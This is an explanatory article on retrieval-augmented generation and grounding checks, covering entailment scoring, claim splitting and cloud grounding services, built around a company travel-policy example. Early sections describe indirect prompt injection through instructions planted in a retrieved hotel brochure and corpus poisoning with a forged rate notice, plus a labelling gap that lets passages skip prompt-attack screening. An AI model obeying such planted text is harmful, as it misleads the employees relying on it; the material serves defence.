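# Grounding checks and prompt-injection defences in retrieval-augmented generation

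## Retrieval-augmented generation and the two ways it goes wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. Software first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the most relevant text along with the question. Without that step, the model can use only what it learned in training, which excludes an organisation's private files and anything written since. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of RAG security. Typical uses are customer-support chatbots and assistants that answer staff questions from internal documents.

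Suppose, for example, that a company's travel policy limits hotel rooms to $180 a night. From 1 March, a new version raises the limit to $210 and requires a director's approval for anything above that. On 10 March, an employee asks the company's assistant how much a hotel room may cost.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, the units that it will later store and fetch. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide lists one commercial service's defaults as 800 tokens per passage, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. (A token is a word or part of one, and 800 of them fill roughly a page.) Passage size is a compromise, because a long passage obscures its main point, as Mu and colleagues note, and a short one can cut a thought in half. In the travel policy, a cut in the wrong place would leave the $210 limit in one passage and the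 approval rule in the next, and an assistant that fetched only the first would give an incomplete answer. The overlap makes it likely that some passage contains both.

A second model then turns each passage into an embedding, which OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide defines as a list of numbers whose distance from another such list measures how related the two texts are. OpenAI's two current embedding models produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *p*, it is

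cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

where *q* · *p* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. OpenAI scales every embedding to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction drops out and the sum alone ranks the passages.

This allows search by meaning. OpenAI illustrates it with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares 40% of its words with the question but scores only 28%. The employee can therefore ask about "a room" and find a passage about hotels.

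The embeddings go into an index, the searchable store of passages, and each passage keeps a link to its source document. *How it works*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes this setup for AWS knowledge bases. Embeddings are common in an index but not required. Microsoft also supports keyword search, and reports the best results from running keyword and embedding searches together and re-ranking what they return.

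When a question arrives, the system embeds it with the same embedding model and searches for the nearest passages. OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default and up to fifty on request. Many systems add a re-ranking step, in which another model compares the question with each candidate more closely and keeps the best few. The application then puts the question, the chosen passages and its standing instructions into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer. This process does not change the language model's weights.

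Microsoft recommends a newer, agentic form over this classic one for new systems. In the agentic form, a language model first breaks a complicated question into narrower searches and runs them in parallel. The employee's question might become one search for the limit and another for exceptions to it. The answer still depends on the passages these searches return.

If all goes well, the assistant replies that the limit is $210 a night and that anything above it needs a director's approval. But little in the system bears on whether that answer is right. Similarity scores reflect what a passage is about. The old and new versions of the policy cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their embeddings will be close together, and nothing in the similarity calculation favours the version in force.

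### Answers that the passages do not support

Suppose the search works and the new policy is in the prompt. The model can still reply that the limit is $210 and that a line manager may approve more, which contradicts the passage. Or it can add that the limit includes breakfast, which the passage doesn't mention. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who present *RT4CHART*, a method for detecting such errors, treat both as failures and point out that models make them even when the relevant evidence is in the prompt. Poor retrieval makes things worse. If the search returns only the policy's introduction, the model may invent a plausible figure. Microsoft's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) and indexes* lists "hallucination despite grounding" as a common problem and suggests using citations and clearer instructions to the model to reduce it.

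The defence against this failure is a grounding check, which automatically tests whether the grounding source, usually the retrieved passages, supports the answer's claims. The check typically produces a score, and the system blocks or flags answers that score below a set threshold.

### Passages that mislead the model

The other failure runs the opposite way: the model follows its passages closely, and the passages are the problem.

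In one version, the retrieved text contains instructions. The company's index might hold brochures from partner hotels alongside the travel policy. If someone plants instructions for the model in a brochure, the assistant may obey them and tell every employee that the limit does not apply at that hotel. Placing instructions in a document so that a model reading it will obey them is called indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the attacker works through the prompt that the user sees. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) draws this distinction from earlier work. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. They argued that once a model is connected to search, its input is no longer controlled, because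 anyone who can write a page that the system retrieves can write part of the prompt.

In the other version, someone adds a forged notice to the index that contains no instructions, only a false hotel limit of $400. The search finds the notice, the model reads it, and the assistant reports $400. Adding false or manipulated documents to the index to make answers wrong is called corpus poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, as Mu and colleagues stress. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add that the attacker doesn't need to change the user's prompt either. They also point out that detecting planted instructions, or training a model to ignore them, does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

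It is unclear how much of this happens outside laboratories. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running. Yet it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting them. Misinformation, the entry that includes unsupported output, ranks only seventh, although OWASP places it among the leading risks by recorded incidents. Output that the model's sources don't support therefore seems to be better documented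 than prompt injection.

### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded when the grounding source fully supports it, whether or not the source is right. A grounded answer can therefore be wrong, as the travel policy shows. Each row below is a possible answer on 10 March, when the limit is $210.

| Answer | Passage in the prompt | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $210, with a director's approval above that | New version | Yes | Yes |
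| $180 | Old version | Yes | No |
| $400 | Forged notice | Yes | No |
| $210 | Old version only | No | Yes |
| $250 | New version | No | No |

A perfect grounding check would pass the first three answers, two of which are wrong, and block the last two, one of which is right.

Yu and colleagues adopt the narrow definition on purpose, though it looks like a defect. A company wants its assistant to answer from the policy, even if the model's training data included other hotel limits. If the retrieved text is the only permitted evidence, an auditor can check every claim against it. Testing for truth in general would require another authority on the company's hotel limit, and the policy is the only one.

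The drawback is that any error in the documents can pass straight into the answer. An example in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* guide illustrates this, apparently unintentionally. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The check flags the answer, and its correction feature changes it to 4.5%. That is right if the source is current, but if the rate has since risen to 5%, the feature has replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft tells customers to keep their grounding sources accurate and up to date. Deleting an outdated file may not fix the problem immediately, since OpenAI warns that a removed file may still appear in search results for a short period.

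### What the model, the platform and the application can control

A system such as the travel assistant has three layers, and different people usually run them.

The model's developer decides, through training, how closely the model keeps to the passages and how readily it obeys text inside them. A company that rents the model can switch to another or fine-tune this one (train it further on the company's own examples). Microsoft recommends fine-tuning to change behaviour or style, and retrieval to add fresh knowledge. Neither switching models nor fine-tuning is a quick way to stop one bad answer.

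The application is the travel assistant itself. Its developers write the standing instructions, choose which documents to search and decide what actions an answer can trigger. A misled assistant does less damage if it can only display text than if it can book rooms. OWASP's main advice to developers on prompt injection is to assume that planted instructions will eventually get through, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

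The platform layer sits between the two. It consists of the shared services around a model (retrieval, filters, checks, logs) that apply to every application built on them. An organisation with dozens of assistants has good reason to put its checks there. If every team builds its own, some will set the threshold carelessly, others will forget the check, and the security staff will have to inspect each assistant to find out which. Amazon made this argument in April 2026, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* announced that a customer could enforce one set of safeguards, called a guardrail, on every call its organisation makes to a model on Amazon's Bedrock service. These safeguards can include grounding checks, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). If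 a team adds its own guardrail, both apply and the stricter setting takes effect. Microsoft likewise lets administrators require minimum controls for all models deployed under a subscription. AWS also offers its guardrails for models hosted elsewhere, so an organisation can keep a shared check when it changes models.

A grounding check has to receive the source, the question and the answer as separate items, so the platform relies on the application to label them. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that on Amazon's service, text labelled only as a grounding source goes to the grounding check but skips the prompt-attack filter. A team could switch on both protections for the travel assistant, label the passages only as grounding sources, and have no screening of those passages for planted instructions. The two failures need separate checks,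 and the passages need a second label for both checks to run.

### Where each control acts

Xu and colleagues divide the path from document to answer into six stages and match defences to the points where an attacker can interfere. The map below adapts their scheme to the travel assistant and adds the grounding check and the limits on what the assistant may do.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Control | Layer |
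|---|---|---|---|
| Documents enter the index | Someone adds a forged notice; the old policy stays in | Rules on who may add documents; records of origin; removal of old versions | Platform, with the policy's owners |
| Search selects passages | The old or forged text ranks first; a passage reaches someone with no right to see it | Filters by date and permission; removal of suspect passages | Platform |
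| The application builds the prompt | A brochure's planted instructions go in with the policy | Screening for instructions; marking passages as untrusted | Platform and application |
| The model writes the answer | It obeys the brochure, or relies on one false passage | Training against planted instructions; methods that limit the weight of any one passage | Model and application |
| The answer goes out | It contains a claim that no passage supports | Grounding check | Platform |
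| The assistant acts on the answer | It books a room at $400 | Limits on its tools; a person's approval | Application |

Research is spread unevenly across these rows. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly present attacks, 42 act on the first row, before any search takes place, compared with four of the 56 that mainly present defences. Paper counts reflect researchers' interests, which are only loosely related to risk, but most of the published defences start working after the forged notice is already in the index.

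## How a grounding check compares an answer with its sources

Suppose the travel assistant has the new policy in its prompt and replies, "The limit is $210. Above that your manager must approve." The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong because the policy requires a director's approval. A grounding check has to catch this error using only the passage, the question and the answer.

Most checks rely on entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. An entailment model takes two texts and returns three probabilities: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. If the model is given all the retrieved text and the whole answer at once, it can miss an unsupported sentence among supported ones. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence news summary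 whose last sentence has no support in the article. Given both full texts, an entailment model returned a 0.91 probability of entailment. When it compared one sentence of the article with one of the summary at a time, it found no article sentence that entailed the summary's last sentence.

Comparing small pieces of text raised one model's balanced accuracy from 56% to 71% across six sets of summaries. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a check passes and the share of unsupported texts that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. A model trained on additional data gained less than half a percentage point, so better models seem to need small pieces less. However, a single verdict on the whole answer, even if always correct, would not show which sentence is wrong.

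A grounding check usually splits the answer into claims and skips sentences that assert nothing. It then searches for evidence for each claim and tests whether the evidence entails it. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a support score and compares that score with a threshold.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A claim is one checkable statement, and some sentences contain none. "Happy to help with your trip!" makes no claim that a source could support, so a check that scored it would penalise a good answer for including a polite remark. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three annotators review answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and only 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring long answers, ignores advice, opinion and fiction.

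Metropolitansky and Larson's own splitter, Claimify, uses a large language model in three steps. It first removes sentences with nothing to verify and trims the unverifiable parts of others. It then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", for instance, a reader can't tell who "they" are, which policy they mean or which year comes next. If the question and the neighbouring sentences settle the matter, Claimify rewrites the sentence. If they don't, it discards it. Finally, it breaks what remains into claims that make sense on their own, with inferred words in brackets. The assistant's answer might become:

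- The limit [for a hotel room] is $210 [a night].
- Above [$210 a night], your manager must approve [the room].

A fact-checker can reasonably discard an ambiguous sentence if it would otherwise judge the wrong claim. If a grounding check does the same, the employee still sees the sentence, but it hasn't been checked. The splitting procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also stops when the context doesn't settle what a sentence means. A platform that uses such a splitter should probably flag these sentences instead of ignoring them. Splitters can also drop details without warning. Claimify's claims covered about 88% of the verifiable details in the test sentences, so the entailment model would never check the other 12%.

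It is not obvious how finely to split an answer, but checking single sentences does seem to help. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells. On summaries of long news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. In 15 cases the full system was right and that component was wrong. In eight of those, the full system was right because it read the summary one sentence at a time and isolated a single wrong detail.

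The case for splitting an answer into units smaller than sentences is weaker. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small checking model of the same name, tested whether breaking each sentence into separate facts helps. This multiplied the cost by two to four. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Finer splitting does show which half of a sentence is wrong, which helps someone correcting it. It also changes the score, as the next step shows.

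### From entailment probabilities to a support score

For each claim, the check asks the entailment model about every passage and keeps the highest probability. Call this the claim's best probability:

*b*(*c*) = max over passages *d* of *P*(*d* entails *c*)

A common support score is the share of claims whose best probability reaches a cut-off, often 0.5:

support score = (number of claims with *b*(*c*) ≥ 0.5) / (number of claims)

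Suppose the model gives the claim about the $210 limit a best probability of 0.97 and the claim about the manager 0.04. One of the two claims passes the cut-off, so the answer scores 0.5 and fails a threshold of 0.7. The cut-off determines whether a claim counts as supported, while the threshold limits how many unsupported claims an answer may contain.

A stricter alternative scores the whole answer by its weakest claim:

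weakest-claim score = min over claims *c* of *b*(*c*)

The table compares the two scores, using invented probabilities.

| Answer | Best probabilities | Share of claims supported | Weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is $210. Above that your manager must approve." | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| The same answer plus two true sentences about the policy | 0.97, 0.04, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
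| "The limit is $210. Anything dearer needs sign-off from a director." | 0.97, 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

At a threshold of 0.7, a check based on the share of supported claims passes the middle answer, although it contains the same error as the first. Adding supported claims raises an answer's score without removing the error. Punctuation also affects the score if the check treats each sentence as a claim. If the assistant had written "The limit is $210, and above that your manager must approve", the answer would contain one unsupported claim and score 0.

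Padding an answer can't raise its weakest-claim score, but this score fails the last answer, which is correct and only worded differently from the policy. Longer answers are more likely to be wrongly failed in this way. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about 40% of fully supported ten-claim answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Under the share rule with a threshold of 0.7, such an answer fails only if the checker rejects four or more claims, which would happen about once in a thousand answers.

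Laban and colleagues averaged each sentence's best probability instead of applying a cut-off. In their news example, the probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 average 0.67. Over their six datasets, averaging reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 68.8% for scoring by the weakest sentence. That result comes from short news summaries and a 2021 entailment model, and scoring by the weakest sentence should improve as checkers make fewer mistakes. The weakest claim is probably more useful for the travel assistant, because its answers are short and one wrong sentence can cost money. The share of supported claims is more useful for tracking the quality of long answers over time.

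### When a claim needs two passages

Both scores use the best single passage for each claim. *An Auditable Symbolic-RAG-Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (2026), which describes a chatbot that answers visitors from a company's documents, formally requires that each claim about the company be entailed by at least one retrieved passage. MiniCheck is built on the same assumption, and its developers found no need to relax it in any of the datasets they studied.

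The check can reject a correct claim that depends on more than one passage. Suppose the travel policy is split so that the $210 limit is in one passage and "Rooms above the limit require a director's approval" is in another. The assistant has both and says that a $250 room needs a director's approval. This follows from the two passages together, but the first doesn't include the approval rule and the second doesn't include the figure. If their entailment probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the check uses the higher one, 0.3, and rejects the claim.

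Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would let the claim through, but it would also let the claim through if the search had missed the $210 passage and the model had generated the limit without a source. The highest probability is 0.3 whether or not the search finds that passage, so no cut-off can separate the two cases.

In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared ways of checking an answer against several passages, using 4,026 cases built from questions that require several facts. Some cases contained all the evidence, while others lacked a necessary fact, offered only irrelevant text or contradicted the answer. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a check's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Judging each answer by its highest-scoring passage gave an F1 of 0.32 for supported answers. A model that read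 all the passages as one text reached 0.85, as did SURE-RAG, which scores passages separately but feeds the overall pattern of scores, including disagreements, to a small classifier.

The gap probably exaggerates the problem. A crude count of shared words scored 0.64, twice the highest-passage rule's score, so the test cases contain clues that have little to do with entailment. The rule also took the highest probability for each of the three labels, and the irrelevant passages in every fully supported case would have given "neither" a strong score. But the logical problem remains, and the remedy is to give the checker the passages together. Overlap between neighbouring passages helps only when the two facts are close together in the same document.

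Using the best passage also means that, when the sources disagree, a check that looks only for support will pass an answer backed by any one of them. If the prompt contains both the old and the new policy, the check will pass either "The limit is $180", which the old policy entails, or "The limit is $210", which the new one entails.

### Small entailment models

Any model that can compare two texts can do a grounding check, and the choice of model largely determines the cost. MiniCheck's best version has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tiny by current standards. Its accuracy on a benchmark of about 13,000 claims was nearly the same as GPT-4's, but checking them cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices.

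Its developers achieved this mainly through training data. They used GPT-3.5 to split a claim into facts and GPT-4 to write two sentences for each fact that supported it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The small model could learn from such pairs to combine evidence across sentences and to detect when a piece is missing. The developers used 14,000 examples made by this and a related method, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

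The model returns only a score for each claim, so it does not show which words are wrong or which part of the passage contradicts them.

### Models that label each word

LettuceDetect checks an answer without splitting it into claims. The model receives the passages, the question and the answer as one text and estimates, for each token of the answer, the probability that the sources do not support it (Kovács and Recski, 2025). Software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a highlighted span. In the travel answer, it should ideally highlight "your manager".

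The training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words. In one answer, the third quartile was described as splitting off the "highest 75%" of the data, where the source had "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)". The annotators marked only the words "highest 75%". A check that scored the whole sentence would have to either reject a mostly correct explanation or miss the error.

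The two original versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters and process 30 to 60 answers a second on a single graphics processor. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes later versions that cover seven languages. The model receives the whole answer and all the passages together, so pronouns stay with the words they refer to, and the model can in principle combine information from two passages. But the original versions accept only 4,096 tokens. Ten passages of 800 tokens, the defaults in OpenAI's retrieval service, would take up about twice that.

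### Large models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as the checker if its prompt explains the task. The judge in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) receives a document and one statement, and its instructions require every fact in the statement to be "stated in the document or follow directly from it". It must answer no if the statement adds any detail, even a plausible one, and must not use outside knowledge. Changing the standard means editing the prompt, whereas a small entailment model would need new training examples.

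A large judge costs much more. Running GPT-4 on the MiniCheck benchmark cost a little under one cent per claim, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims. Model prices have changed since 2024, but a large judge still adds at least one model call to each answer, and the employee has to wait for it.

According to Hobbs and Hinson, several companies released cheaper "decision models" in 2026, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. GauntletScore checks every claim with two of these models and calls a slower general-purpose model unless both find clear support. The two fast models settled 20% of the test claims on their own and were right on 98.7% of those. The slower model handled the other 80%, so the saving was modest, though the developers had tuned this configuration for accuracy, not cost.

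### Checks on names and numbers

Some checks look only at the details that readers are most likely to act on. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and find the best-matching stretch of evidence for each. They then compute three values:

- a name match, which is 1 if one text contains the other and otherwise depends on how many words they share;
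- a meaning match, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings;
- a number match, the count of numbers that appear in both texts divided by the count of distinct numbers that appear in either.

One method scores the support for each detail in an answer with a weighted sum of several measures. The weights depend on the type of detail, so the number match counts most when the detail is a number. The method subtracts a penalty if simple patterns reveal a conflict with the source, such as a different date.

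The number match can give a correct figure and an outdated one the same score. Suppose the evidence reads "From 1 March, the limit rises from $180 to $210." It contains three numbers, so the correct figure of $210 scores 1/3, as does the outdated $180. The conflict patterns or another kind of check must tell them apart. The meaning match has a similar weakness with the travel assistant's error, since "manager" and "director" are close in meaning.

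To rule out accidental matches, Jia and colleagues recompute a detail's support after removing the best piece of evidence, and again after removing capitals, punctuation, spacing and symbols. They treat the detail as doubtful if its support drops sharply. In their experiments, this stability test contributed more than any other component. It may wrongly flag facts that the documents state only once, such as the director's approval in the travel policy.

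These calculations take little compute, but the published results also depend on fine-tuning, which takes more. Jia and colleagues used the scores to label training data, then fine-tuned language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to mark unsupported details directly. On average, the fine-tuned models ranked a randomly chosen bad answer as riskier than a good one 80% to 88% of the time, two to three points better than the strongest earlier method. It is unclear how well the name and number rules would work without that training.

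### RT4CHART: a local check and a global one

Checking an answer against each passage separately misses claims that rely on two passages together, while checking it against all the passages at once can miss a small contradiction in a long text. RT4CHART, from Yu and colleagues, uses both methods, one after the other.

A language model first splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. It receives only the answer, so the sources cannot influence how it words a claim. It is instructed to keep every negation, quantity and date, and every "may" or "might". Each claim stays linked to the sentence it came from.

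The local check divides the retrieved text into windows of 25 sentences, with 10 sentences of overlap. A judge model labels every claim against every window as entailed, contradicted or not in the text. A fixed rule then combines the labels for each claim. If any window contradicts the claim, the local label is "contradicted". If none contradicts it and at least one supports it, the label is "entailed". Otherwise, the label is "not in context".

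In the global check, the judge reconsiders each claim against the full text. If the local check found support or a contradiction, the judge also receives the relevant window as a hint, but it must find its evidence again in the full text. Otherwise, the judge searches without a hint. The final step flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported, which is the weakest-claim rule applied to labels instead of probabilities.

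Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a free-trial policy of four sentences. One limits extensions to the free-trial plan, another limits them to new users who have verified their identity, a third gives the length of the trial, and the last allows eligible users one extension of seven days. The answer contains the claim that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. With windows of two sentences, no window contains all the necessary facts, so the local label is "not in context". The global check combines the facts and changes the label to "entailed". The answer also contains a promise of priority email support, which is not in the policy, so that claim stays unsupported after both checks.

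The workload grows quickly. Sixty retrieved sentences give four windows, so the judge makes 20 local and 5 global decisions for an answer with five claims. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the whole process cost about one cent per answer.

The researchers tested RT4CHART on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers that annotators relabelled after finding that the original labels missed many errors. RT4CHART flagged 72% of the answers that contained errors, and 85% of the answers it flagged did contain one, for an F1 of 0.776. The best competitor, Vectara's commercial detector, raised no false alarms but found only 27% of the faulty answers, for an F1 of 0.424.

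Most of that lead seems to come from using a language model as the judge, and little from the two stages. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the sources and the answer in a single prompt and asked for the unsupported parts, F1 was already 0.727. The full procedure added only about 0.05, but it helped much more with locating the errors, where F1 rose from 0.081 to 0.404. A platform that only blocks or passes answers can therefore get most of the benefit from the single prompt with a fraction of the work, while claim-by-claim checking is much more useful to an auditor who needs to see what is wrong.

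The global check also helped less consistently than the free-trial example suggests. Removing it lowered F1 on RAGTruth++ from 0.776 to 0.740. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, F1 was 0.845 with or without it, possibly because claims that need widely separated evidence are rare in that set. The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the open-weight model GLM-4.7 raised recall on the larger set from 92% to 99% but cut precision from 78% to 66%, so about a third of the flagged answers had been flagged wrongly.

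RT4CHART treats conflicting sources differently from a check that looks only for support. With both versions of the travel policy in the prompt, the correct answer of $210 contradicts the old version. If the versions fall in different windows, the local label is "contradicted", and the global judge has to overturn it. Yu and colleagues report that the system can flag faithful answers when the retrieved text is internally inconsistent. For the travel assistant, such a flag might be useful because it would draw attention to an outdated policy in the index.

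### Paraphrase and reasonable inference

An answer in the policy's own words is easy to check, but assistants are supposed to rephrase, and strict checkers raise false alarms when they do. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims in a Wikipedia set, while one of its component models accepted 88% on its own. Hobbs and Hinson examined a sample of GauntletScore's errors and found that it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm claims because a trivial detail was missing.

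Inference is harder because people disagree about what follows from a text. The travel policy requires a director's approval for rooms above $210. Most employees would infer that a $150 room needs no approval, but the policy doesn't cover cheaper rooms, and another rule might. A judge instructed that facts must "follow directly" from the document could decide either way. A checker also needs today's date to decide whether "The limit is now $210" follows from "From 1 March, the limit is $210".

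Some inferences sound reasonable but are not supported by the source. If a memo says the company may raise the limit in autumn, "The limit will rise in autumn" is not grounded, although nearly every word matches. Yu and colleagues found 3,540 errors that the original RAGTruth annotators had not marked, and in 18% of them the answer stated an inference as fact. RT4CHART itself sometimes misses such changes in certainty.

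### Negation and swapped roles

The claim "Rooms above $210 do not need a director's approval" contradicts the policy but differs from it by little more than one word. If a splitter drops the "not", the false claim becomes a true one, and no later step can correct the error. Word overlap and embedding similarity are poor at detecting the contradiction, because the claim and the policy share a subject and most of their words.

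Entailment models have a separate label for contradiction, but they may not use it reliably. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) compared RefChecker, a claim-based checker, with legal experts' labels. RefChecker extracted claims well in English and French, but its verdicts on them were weaker, especially for contradictions. A contradicted claim wrongly labelled "neither" still counts as unsupported, so the mistake affects the support score only if the checker labels the claim "entailed".

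An answer can also swap the roles in its source, turning "Employees need a director's approval above $210" into "Directors need an employee's approval above $210." A check on names and numbers would miss this error because the people and the amount are correct. Entailment models can miss it too, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (2026), so the paper's system extracts the relations in an answer, such as who approves what, and compares them with the source.

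### Arithmetic

If the policy's limit is $210 a night, it follows that a three-night stay may cost up to $630. A rule that looks for matching numbers will reject this claim because 630 doesn't appear in the policy. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares numbers. In a test on 29,320 claims, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, roughly 0.5% of each group, so it hardly distinguished between them.

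The opposite error is a false statement that uses correct numbers. In one RAGTruth case, the source reported 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source, so finding the mistake requires working out what each one refers to. About a quarter of the previously unmarked errors that Yu and colleagues found involved numbers or logic.

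### Pronouns that lose their referent

The sentence "Above that your manager must approve" is unclear on its own, but replacing "that" with what it refers to may not make the check more accurate. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, GPT-4 rewrote claims to make them self-contained, changing between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. Accuracy did not improve for any checker, and the best MiniCheck model lost 0.6 points. This is probably because the passage already supplies the context. Next to a policy on hotel rooms, "that" almost certainly means the hotel limit.

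This protection fails when the answer covers two subjects. Suppose the assistant writes, "The hotel limit is $210 and the meal limit is $60. Above that your manager must approve." The last sentence could refer to either limit or to both. Jia and colleagues' method links a pronoun to the most recently mentioned name or thing, here the meal limit. If managers approve expensive meals but not expensive rooms, the check would pass a sentence that sends an employee booking an expensive room to the wrong person.

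## Grounding checks on Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a grounding check as a cloud service, so a company can use one without training or running its own checking model. The services return different results for the travel assistant's faulty answer, "The limit is $210. Above that your manager must approve". Amazon's scores the answer as a whole, Google's can also score each sentence, and Microsoft's can identify the unsupported words and rewrite them.

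### Amazon Bedrock: grounding and relevance

Amazon's check, part of its Bedrock service, scores each answer on how well the source supports it (grounding) and how well it addresses the question (relevance). In AWS's example, the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant, so a check that used only the grounding score would accept it.

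The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and an answer must meet both thresholds. The service rejects a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. When an application supplies several sources, the service evaluates them together, so it can in principle accept a claim that depends on two passages, such as that a $250 room needs a director's approval.

The check has two tiers. In the Classic tier, the default, anything the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing such as "Happy to help with your trip!" The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and gives more consistent scores to answers that differ only in wording. It also requires the customer to let AWS process requests in other regions, which may rule it out for companies with strict rules on where their data goes.

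The same answer can score differently in the two tiers, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. It suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses of the Standard tier. Customers can also switch by accident, because updating a Standard guardrail without restating the tier resets it to Classic. The old thresholds then apply to Classic's stricter scores.

Many chat assistants stream their answers, displaying text while the model is still writing. Amazon's service checks each piece of an answer for relevance and counts the whole answer as relevant if any piece passes. It can't classify an answer as irrelevant until the last piece has failed, and by then the user may have read the rest.

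AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to handle streamed text. By default, the service holds back each batch of text until it has scanned it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so a user may see unsuitable text before the service blocks what follows. Even when the service holds back each batch, it can't reliably judge whether the whole answer is relevant, because a later batch could still make it so.

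### Google: one sentence, one claim

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes the check grounding API, which can check any piece of text. The API takes an answer, a set of reference texts that Google calls facts, and a citation threshold. It returns a support score from 0 to 1 and a list of claims, with citations to the facts that support them. It doesn't receive the question, so it can't check whether the answer is relevant to it.

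The API treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly true claim as ungrounded. For example, a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but says the company was founded in 1975 is ungrounded. The API skips sentences that need no support, such as "Here is what I found."

In another example, the facts are two short descriptions of the film *Titanic*. The answer reads, "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The API cites a fact for the sentence about Cameron but none for the sentence about the cast, because Winslet was in the film and Pitt wasn't. The answer scores 0.54, which fits Google's description that the score loosely approximates the share of grounded claims.

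With any score based on the share of supported claims, extra correct sentences can lift an answer that contains an unsupported claim over the threshold. An application can avoid this by requesting a score for each sentence and rejecting the answer if any sentence scores too low. Google made sentence scores generally available in April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*.

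The citation threshold, 0.6 by default, sets the minimum confidence for citing a fact in support of a claim, so a higher setting produces fewer but stronger citations. It is not a pass mark for the answer. The API doesn't block anything, so developers have to decide how their application handles a low score.

Users still need to read the cited text. In one of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a description whose only date is 1912, when the ship sank. The release date is in the other description. This may be a documentation error, but an auditor who followed such a citation would find no support for the claim.

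Google also lets applications attach labels, such as an author or title, to each fact, and takes them into account when checking an answer. If a fact about Toronto is labelled with Wikipedia as its author, an answer that attributes it to the Government of Ontario is less well grounded. The travel assistant could use a label to record which version of the policy a passage comes from.

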